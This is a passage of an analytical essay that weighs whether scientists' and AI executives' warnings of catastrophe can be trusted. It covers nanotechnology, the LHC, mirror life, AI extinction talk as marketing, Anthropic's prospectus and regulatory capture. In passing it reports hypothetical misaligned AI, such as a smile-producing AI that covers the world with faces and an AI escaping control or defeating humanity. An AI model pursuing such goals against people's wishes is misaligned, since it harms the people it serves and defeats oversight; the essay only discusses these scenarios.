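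Smalley had argued that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control each atom, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his designs, like the enzymes in living cells, had no such fingers. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He wrote that the ones he knew of worked only in water, and so could never make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that Smalley's questions "reach beyond chemistry to systems engineering", and that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said they would prevent most unwanted reactions by mechanically pushing reactive molecules together in the right position.

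Smalley thought this showed that Drexler did not understand chemistry. He wrote that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because many surrounding atoms have to be guided too. Each man counted as an expert in the field he thought mattered, and a layperson could not work out which field mattered by comparing their degrees.

Drexler and Smalley also attacked each other's motives. Drexler suggested that Smalley was denying the danger to protect research funding. Smalley, who had just read school essays full of fear about self-copying robots, told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Both charges were plausible, but neither had any bearing on whether the chemistry would work. Commercial interests were also involved. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that an industry lobbyist mocked Drexler's ideas as fantasies, although politicians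 believed they were paying for those ideas.

By 2003 Drexler had moved away from his own most frightening scenario and was describing desktop factories without any "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Nobody has built an assembler of the kind he proposed. This is consistent with both Smalley's view that it is impossible and Drexler's complaint that nobody had funded the engineering.

### The Large Hadron Collider

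Insiders offered the reassurance about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons. Critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth and consume the planet. Walter Wagner, who had trained in nuclear physics, and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to prevent the start-up, Physics World reported. Otto Rössler, a German pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that the world might end little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions.

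These critics had no evident financial stake, but they knew less particle physics than the people they criticised. Rössler admitted that the warning came from "a group almost devoid of credentials in the field", according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson. Two journals rejected Rössler's work, and a gravity specialist whom CERN consulted found the argument invalid.

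The people who assessed the danger had much closer ties to the collider. CERN's management commissioned *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), and four of its five authors worked at CERN. Particle physicists also remembered 1993, when the US Congress cancelled a larger collider after spending $2 billion on it. Many of them lost their jobs, and some blamed the cancellation partly on quarrels among physicists.

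*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the case for the safety of particle colliders kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 report said that any black holes would evaporate at once, through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. When a respected physicist questioned the prediction in 2004, CERN commissioned further work. John Ellis, the first author of CERN's 2008 safety report, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". This sequence could mean that physicists were looking for any argument that gave the answer they wanted, but honest researchers who were confident on general grounds would have done roughly the same, fixing each flaw in the argument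 as someone found it.

Those general grounds were that cosmic rays, many of them with more energy than the LHC's protons, have been striking the Earth since it formed. Ellis and colleagues estimated that nature had carried out the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes on this planet. This left a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC might stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the report, closed the gap by pointing to eight white dwarfs that still exist even though they are dense enough to have trapped such black holes. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then reviewed the report. CERN describes the committee as 20 independent external scientists, though its job is to advise CERN's own council.

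A deeper objection came from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. A safety report, they noted, gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, the true risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

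Experts do make such mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite estimates that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would deserve retraction if all journals received close scrutiny. An earlier American collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in its safety case, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny. In 1954, by contrast, American weapons designers expected a bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients.

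For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at risk, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the probability of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

Their own institute at Oxford studied threats to humanity, so they had a professional interest in the subject. But readers can check the algebra. The weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof that black holes are harmless does not make dangerous black holes likely, because known physics would also have to be wrong in several other ways. The authors acknowledge that Giddings and Mangano's successive arguments back one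 another up in case one fails, and that more independent checking could reduce the remaining risk.

The LHC has run at close to full energy since 2015, and the five years in Rössler's warning have long passed. That doesn't rule out every scenario, because Giddings and Mangano calculated that in a universe with one extra dimension a stable black hole could need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth. The survival of white dwarfs is therefore still better evidence of safety than the absence of a disaster so far.

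### Mirror life

The proteins, DNA and sugars in living things twist in particular directions. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of these molecules. At a workshop in February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended that the US National Science Foundation support steps towards making them. One participant told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was cool.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror life, argued in *Science* that such organisms could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* quotes their conclusion that, without compelling reassurance, "mirror[ed] organisms should not be created." Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had shared a 2019 grant to develop the technology. John Glass, an expert on synthetic cells, realised that some 20 years of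 his own research might contribute to a catastrophe. Their warnings are persuasive because they went against the scientists' own interests, and more so because the scientists knew how to build much of what they were warning about.

The concern started with others, however. Around 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, began compiling files on biological catastrophes. From 2019 it paid for work by Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist already known for warning about his own invention, a way of spreading engineered genes through wild populations. Esvelt took the concern to the microbiologist David Relman in 2022, and Relman consulted immunologists and ecologists, hoping someone would find an error. The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, supports the organisation that studies the risk.

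The donor's money explains why anyone asked the question in 2019, when chemists had briefly raised it in the 1990s and nobody had followed it up. A sceptic could also attribute the warning itself to the donor's search for catastrophes, but the money explains less well why Adamala and Glass accepted an answer that counted against their own work. Ornes reports that in 2023 and 2024 the group asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would be an existential threat.

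The episode also shows how narrow expertise can be. Glass recalls that nobody at the 2019 workshop specialised in immunology or infectious disease, so the experts in building the organism did not know what it would do to a body. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was not worried at first because antibodies can recognise almost any shape. He changed his mind when he realised that mirror bacteria might escape the earlier steps that alert the immune system.

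Some scientists remain unconvinced. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, says that a mirror organism is far beyond present science and opposes a broad ban on early research. Zhu knows the chemistry well and would lose from such a ban. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms in Texas, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with ordinary ones. Others point out that the immune system already recognises some sugars in both mirror-image forms.

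So far the warning has changed what scientists do. UNESCO has recommended a moratorium on creating mirror cells, which, if it holds, will prevent anyone from finding out whether the warning was right. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the authors know of nobody now trying to make mirror bacteria. Two of the authors, writing for Think Global Health, estimated that the technology was 10 to 30 years away at the time of the 2024 warning.

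### Knowledge against independence

| Case | Who warned | What they stood to gain or lose | How well they knew the technology | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Its inventors | Lost research time, gained control of the rules | Very well | Rules, later relaxed; no epidemic |
| Nuclear winter | Atmospheric scientists and Sagan | Risked reputations, advanced a political cause | Climate well, fires poorly | Kuwait prediction failed; theory still in dispute |
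| Nanotechnology | Drexler, then Joy | Drexler's life's work; little for Joy | Drexler's grasp of chemistry disputed; Joy an outsider | No assembler |
| Large Hadron Collider | Rössler, Wagner and others | No evident financial stake | Less than CERN's physicists | Collider has run without harm |
| Mirror life | Researchers, some of whom had worked towards it | Gave up a line of research; a donor supported the inquiry | Very well, once several fields combined | Nobody known to be building it |

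People who know a new technology well usually have a stake in it. They learn about it over years of paid work, among colleagues whose good opinion they need. Those who think the technology is pointless tend to leave early. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists use it for their research, and Johnson doubts that anyone could find qualified judges in the other half who had no ties to the first.

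Choosing judges purely for independence would not help much. A neutral outsider who understands very little might warn of a real danger 50% of the time and of an unreal one 40% of the time. Their warning would raise a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to only 12%, while the warning from the well-informed speaker who gains by warning, in the earlier fictitious example, raised it to 14%.

Scientists in neighbouring fields often offer a better compromise. Relman knew enough about infection to follow the argument about mirror life and had not built a career on making it. The Meteorological Office was in a similar position on the Kuwait fires. But such people can come under pressure too. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, once put the risk from the LHC at no more than one in 50 million. Ellis told colleagues he had contacted Rees and "extracted" a statement that Rees had never made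 an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. CERN officials were under instructions to say that the probability was zero rather than very small.

Insiders also differ in expertise and motive. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) recalls the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100. The engineers knew the hardware better and had less responsibility for the launch schedule. Anyone who treated all insiders as one interest group would have missed the most useful disagreement.

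### How little a quiet outcome proves

None of the five dangers has killed people on the scale feared, but this is almost no evidence of how often such warnings are wrong, because the cases were chosen for being famous and contested rather than at random. Adding the chemists who warned in 1974 that spray-can gases were destroying the ozone layer would make scientific alarm look more reliable, while adding forgotten cranks would make it look less so. No list could include a warning of human extinction that came true, since nobody would be left to compile it.

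A danger that people avoid also looks just like a false alarm. Suppose a listener thought a danger had a 10% chance of being real, and that a real danger would certainly lead to disaster without precautions. If people took precautions that would prevent nine disasters in ten, the absence of a disaster should lower the estimate only to 9%. If they took none, and a real danger would have become apparent nine times in ten, it should lower the estimate to 1%. The Kuwait fires and the LHC are more informative than the moratorium on mirror life because in both cases the event went ahead and people saw what happened. Recombinant DNA research also began under a moratorium, but it became more informative as regulators relaxed the rules and the technique spread.

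A warning that proves false may still have been reasonable. Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares such warnings to chest pains in an emergency room. Doctors investigate many that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is so much worse. He argues that the worse the possible outcome, the less probable it needs to be before people take it seriously, and the surer critics must be before they dismiss it. Taken too far, this rule would let anyone stop anything by describing a big enough disaster. To prevent this, Price would rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, but they will often have a stake in the matter.

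## Is the warning a sales pitch?

Unlike Paul Berg and Kate Adamala, who did not sell the organisms they warned about, the heads of the frontier AI companies sell AI, and many critics think they talk about extinction because it helps them sell it. Serazio summarizes the argument as "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." AI is extremely expensive to build, and its makers have yet to prove that they can earn the money back. When Serazio was writing in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were hoping for trillion-dollar stock market listings. Companies that want such valuations need investors to believe they own the most powerful technology in history, and saying that it could kill everyone makes it sound extremely powerful.

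Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are also telling the public that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment, and that they draw attention away from the damage AI is already doing. He calls this "criti-hype", a word Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic takes a company's boast at face value and spreads it by turning it into a warning. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's jibe that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning advertising so effective that people cannot help buying. Anyone who campaigns against such advertising also promotes the claim that it works. At the AI companies, the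 same people often make both the boast and the criticism.

Calling a warning "hype" assumes that it is inflated, so Seymour needs a separate argument that the danger is unreal. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so it cannot plan to get rid of people. Whether he is right is an engineering question, which the companies' commercial motives cannot settle.

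### Sincere warnings can still sell

Critics who call the warnings a sales pitch could mean that executives warn in order to sell, or only that the warnings help sales whatever the executives intend. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he insisted that the talk of extinction there "is not a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, and that it is part of the sell "intentional or not". Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who supported him, believe what they say. Alexander replies to the critics by attacking the idea of a conspiracy to raise share prices, but neither Serazio's argument nor Seymour's depends on such a conspiracy.

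A warning that executives would give whether or not the danger were real is almost no evidence of danger. But if they are saying what they believe and it happens to be profitable, the profit alone does not make a false alarm more likely.

It can still matter indirectly. Over the years, people may come to believe what suits them. A company can also influence which of its employees' sincere opinions the public hears. Seymour wonders why a senior employee would make what looks like an officially approved statement about extinction. One possible answer is that such statements do the company little harm, whereas it would object much more to an employee saying the product did not work. The public would then hear a skewed selection of sincere views. This might help to explain why Hubinger could speak freely while still at Anthropic, but it does not explain Coxon, who resigned.

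### Who would buy because of a warning?

A warning of extinction is a strange way to sell office software. Customers want a program that does what it is told, and the usual warning is that future AI may not. Destructive power is also a poor guide to usefulness, since a virus could kill millions of people and still be useless for office work. Danger is better evidence of usefulness if the listener imagines a future AI that would have to plan, persuade and write software to defeat humanity. Such an AI could certainly do office work, but it is not the AI that companies sell today.

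Serazio's research suggests that the companies know this. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In his examples, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and handles a eulogy. Customers also seem to respond to practical matters. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this disappointing by the company's standards. He blames the practical quality of its models compared with OpenAI's, and Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data.

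The charge is more plausible for investors, who are paying for what AI may become. One might expect a risk of extinction to put them off, but it need not. Suppose there is a probability p that AI kills everyone, and that if it does not, an AI company's shares will be worth A and some other company's shares B. If everyone dies, both are worthless. The expected values are then

AI company: (1 − p) × A

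other company: (1 − p) × B

Raising p lowers the value of both investments in the same proportion, so the AI company remains just as attractive relative to the other. But if a warning also persuades investors that AI will be immensely powerful, it raises A. An investor who cares only about returns could therefore see a sincere warning of extinction as a reason to buy the AI company's shares.

This holds only as long as nobody acts on the warning. Warnings make a ban or a strict limit on the technology more likely, and either would reduce A without changing B. In September 2026 the magazine Current Affairs ran the headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. Whether warnings are profitable therefore depends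 largely on whether and how governments respond.

### What the executives said before they had companies

If executives had invented the danger to promote their products, we would expect them to have started warning of it only once they had something to promote. But Alexander writes that the company leaders "were giving the exact same warnings before they had AI companies". They did give warnings before then, but the warnings were not exactly the same.

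Elon Musk, who went on to co-found OpenAI, is the simplest case. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014, he guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He also called for government oversight and, according to Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014), spoke of a technology that could escape its inventors' control. He had already invested in AI companies, including Vicarious, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. Silicon UK reported that he told his interviewer he invested to keep "an eye on what’s going on" rather than for commercial reasons. Listeners may doubt this explanation, but he was running a car company and a rocket company, and had little to gain from making people afraid of AI.

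Sam Altman wrote in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* notes that OpenAI did not yet exist. But Altman already had experience selling technology as head of Y Combinator, which invests in young companies. In June 2015 he told an audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, adds that he had recently invested in a company working on AI safety, and that he would have spent perhaps $100 billion on such research if he had been President Obama.

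*Should AI Be Open?* (2015) recounts that Musk and Altman announced OpenAI that December, with themselves as co-chairs. The warnings came first, so nobody made them up to sell ChatGPT. But Altman's came less than a year before the announcement, and Seymour points out that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Even if a belief was sincere in 2014, it could still help to raise money in 2015.

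### Amodei in 2011 and 2013

Alexander's most striking example is Dario Amodei. On 27 October 2013, Amodei discussed AI risk at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky founded. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford University (MIRI, 2014). He had no AI company or job in the industry, so a commercial motive cannot explain why he took part.

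However, he spent most of the discussion disagreeing with the person giving the warning. At the start of the full transcript (MIRI, 2014), Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, says that he, Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky then described an AI programmed to produce smiles. It makes people happy while that is its only way to produce them, but once it is powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, it covers the world with those instead. Amodei thought this would be "a very strangely written AI". It would need a detailed understanding of what pleases people to make them smile in the first place, so he found it odd that its programmers would have given it such a crude goal.

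Amodei also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might first make mistakes that disabled them. He expected people could learn a lot by inspecting an AI's internal workings, and he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about persuading scientists and officials to take safety seriously. He accepted that an AI could in principle pursue a worthless goal with great intelligence. He did not say how likely a catastrophe was.

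Amodei had been even more doubtful two years earlier. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published notes of a telephone call in which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put the chance of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Amodei, who was also on the call, replied that "there may or may not be a bomb". If there was one, he said, it might look quite different from what they imagined, and their attempts to defuse it might set it off. He thought it most likely that MIRI's ideas about friendly and unfriendly AI would not apply at all to what eventually happened.

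Alexander therefore places the start of Amodei's interest in the subject two years too late and the start of his alarm too early. By 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI and worried that competing companies would neglect it. His concern grew as his career in AI advanced, and he now puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A critic could say that his incentives changed along with his opinions, and a defender could answer that he changed his mind because he saw the technology improve up close. The early records fit both explanations, but they rule out the idea that he simply brought an old conviction with him into business.

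One episode from 2017 counts somewhat against a commercial explanation for the warnings. Amodei had hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy, and Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent a dangerous race. In a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This suggests that the executive most concerned with raising money did not see alarm as a way to do it. But the account is one participant's memory of an old quarrel, and the AI market was very different then.

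Having something to sell is also a poor predictor of who gives these warnings. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, by Alexander's account, and says he is not worried, even though voicing fear would help him if it were reliable advertising. Yoshua Bengio warns of catastrophe without a frontier company to promote, as do many of the academics in the survey by Grace and colleagues. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. Yet the early warnings he lists include those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, so the industry may have amplified the concern but was not its only source.

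### What Anthropic told its investors

If talk of extinction is a pitch to investors, it should be most prominent when a company is asking them for money. Anthropic published its prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. A company must file this form with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and spent about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages on risks. Those 94 pages cover every threat to the business, including competition, a dispute with the Pentagon and damage to Amodei's reputation, so the page count doesn't measure how much of the filing is about existential risk.

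The sentence about extinction is cautious. In the full text printed in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards. It did not say in that sentence whether it shared the concerns or how likely the risks were. It presented the benefits as its own belief, writing that AI would "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater impact than electricity or the internet. It also said AI could bring cures for major diseases and much faster economic growth.

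Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic was playing the danger down "quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company with a grand mission. He takes the risk of extinction very seriously, so he would probably find most corporate language on the subject too mild. But the contrast between the two passages supports him. Anthropic told investors that its technology was enormously powerful, and it cited the benefits to show this.

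The extinction sentence is weak evidence of sincerity too. American companies must tell investors about their main risks, and shareholders may sue if a company leaves one out. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list any danger that the company's staff have discussed in public. The same caution probably explains other unflattering admissions, such as that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

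Another part of the prospectus supports Serazio's argument better. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, without which the company claims it will lose to its rivals. A month earlier, Amodei had cited the same process as a reason for the industry to slow down. The prospectus therefore offers investors a share in the power Amodei warns about, though it hardly uses the warning to sell that share.

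A critic could answer, perhaps correctly, that investors had been reading about extinction since September and needed no reminder. But if a prospectus that emphasized extinction would have confirmed that the warnings are a sales pitch, and one that gave it little attention is also consistent with that, then the prospectus cannot be used as evidence for the charge.

### Why one day's share price proves little

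On 30 November 2026, soon after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This seems to directly support the idea that caution helps a company commercially.

Economists judge whether news moved a share price by comparing the change with the share's usual daily changes, after subtracting the market's overall movement. Anthropic had been listed for less than a month, so nobody knew how much its shares usually moved in a day. Suppose the daily changes had a standard deviation of 4%, which would not be surprising for a newly listed technology company. A 7% move would then be 1.75 standard deviations. If the changes followed a bell curve, moves at least that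 large, up or down, would happen on about 8% of days, though real share prices jump more often than a bell curve predicts.

Over the weekend, while the market was closed, people in the industry had also been passing on rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown, but an investor who believed them had a reason to buy that was unrelated to the delay. Along with the delay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, and he set out the laws he wanted. Investors may have liked the protection against theft or, as Serazio would expect, taken the delay as a sign that the next model was unusually powerful. The price cannot show which of these reasons mattered.

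The opening price may not have lasted the day, either. Investors were reacting to something the company had done at some cost to itself, rather than to a statement that AI might kill people. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate in September would have been a better test, but Anthropic was not yet publicly traded. A convincing study would need many warnings from several listed companies, chosen before anyone looked at the share prices.

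### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics also charge that the warnings divert attention. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in a passage that Price quotes and disputes. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) includes the accusation that the industry uses the threat of apocalypse to misdirect both its opponents and its regulators. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that exaggerating what AI can do has also caused more direct harm, by encouraging people to use it in war and health care before it is ready and to trust its answers when they are wrong.

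In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, the first about existential risks, the second about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that only the content would differ.

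Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large occurring by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

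| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
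| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these results suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. If anything, the other ratings of immediate harm went up. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

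The same experiments give some support to the idea of criti-hype. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. However, Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that this measure may have mixed up how likely people thought an outcome was with how large they thought its impact would be. Serazio's argument also requires people to conclude that AI is good at office work, or a good investment, and the published results do not show whether they did.

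These results also don't show what happens outside an experiment. Participants saw a handful of headlines once, whereas the public has been reading such warnings for years. Participants could also rate themselves very worried about everything at once, but a newspaper that leads with extinction cannot also lead with biased software. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes herself says only that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present problems.

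*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to treat AI as human, contrasts these experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented social and environmental harms less visible. Both findings could be right, because Hoes and Gilardi measured the opinions of ordinary people, not the agendas of legislators or the decisions of funders. A parliamentary committee has limited time and a foundation has limited money, so either could neglect present harms even if its members were as worried about them as before.

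## Who gains from regulating the technology, and who gains from leaving it alone?

Companies could also profit from the laws that follow a warning. If frightened legislators pass rules that only large AI companies can afford to follow, those companies gain even if the warning impressed no customers or investors. This is the charge of regulatory capture, and it is easier to test than the charge of hype because companies have to ask governments for what they want, and their letters, testimony, draft bills and donations often become public.

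The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", not to protect the public as many people assumed. An industry might want money from the state, fixed prices, or restraints on substitutes, as butter producers wanted restraints on margarine. Often it gains most from keeping new competitors out, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. The American board that regulated airlines, for example, had not let a new company start a major route network since 1938. Such rules survive because the few producers who gain a lot from them organise, while each customer loses so little that they hardly notice.

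Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked as a regulator, argued in 1983 that an industry that gains from regulation often has sincere allies. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked having a day without competition from the shops. Politicians could take the bootleggers' money and use the Baptists' moral arguments to justify the bans. Neither group had to lie, or even meet the other. Yandle's bootleggers kept quiet in public, whereas the heads of AI companies give many of the public warnings about AI themselves.

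### The accusation and the replies

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, applied Yandle's idea to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and from open models, which anyone can download and run.

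That October, Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture. Hassabis disagreed, and said governments needed to start discussing the risks early. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks companies invented the whole idea, but it doesn't rebut Andreessen, who had already accepted that some of those giving warnings, whom he called "Baptists", were sincere.

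In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The first point is weaker than it looks, because most of those customers build products on Anthropic's models, and a company can want its customers to thrive while wanting fewer rivals that train their own models. The strength of the second point depends on how the costs of complying with a law vary with company size.

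### What a rule costs a large company and a small one

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on safety reports, outside audits and lawyers. That is 10% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $100 million, which may be more than its profit, but only 0.02% for a company that takes in $50 billion. If the small company gives up, the large one has one less competitor, at little cost to itself.

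A revenue threshold changes who gains from regulation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Cost as a share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 0 |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
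| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

With the threshold, the smallest companies pay nothing and gain an advantage over everyone else. The heaviest burden falls on companies that have just grown large enough to challenge the leaders. A company with a 10% profit margin makes $50 million on revenue of $500 million. If it then crosses the threshold and has to spend $10 million, its revenue must reach $600 million before its profit returns to $50 million. A threshold therefore addresses the complaint that a law would crush start-ups, but it still leaves the very largest companies with some protection.

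Rules that delay products, unlike paperwork requirements, can cost large and small companies the same share of revenue. If a new model would raise a company's revenue by 10%, holding it back for six weeks costs 10% × 6/52, or about 1.2% of a year's revenue. That is roughly $1.2 million for the smaller company and $580 million for the larger one. Executives who ask for more paperwork may want a barrier against newcomers, but a delay would cost their own company a great deal unless it also held back competitors who would otherwise have taken its customers.

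How much a law costs a company depends on its current practices as well as its size. If compliance costs $10 million and a company already spends $8 million of that voluntarily, the law costs it only $2 million more, while a careless rival pays the full amount. This is a reason to suspect self-interest when a company wants its own practices made compulsory. But a company that sincerely thought those practices necessary would also adopt them and ask for the same law, so the request alone is poor evidence of either motive.

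### What the companies asked for

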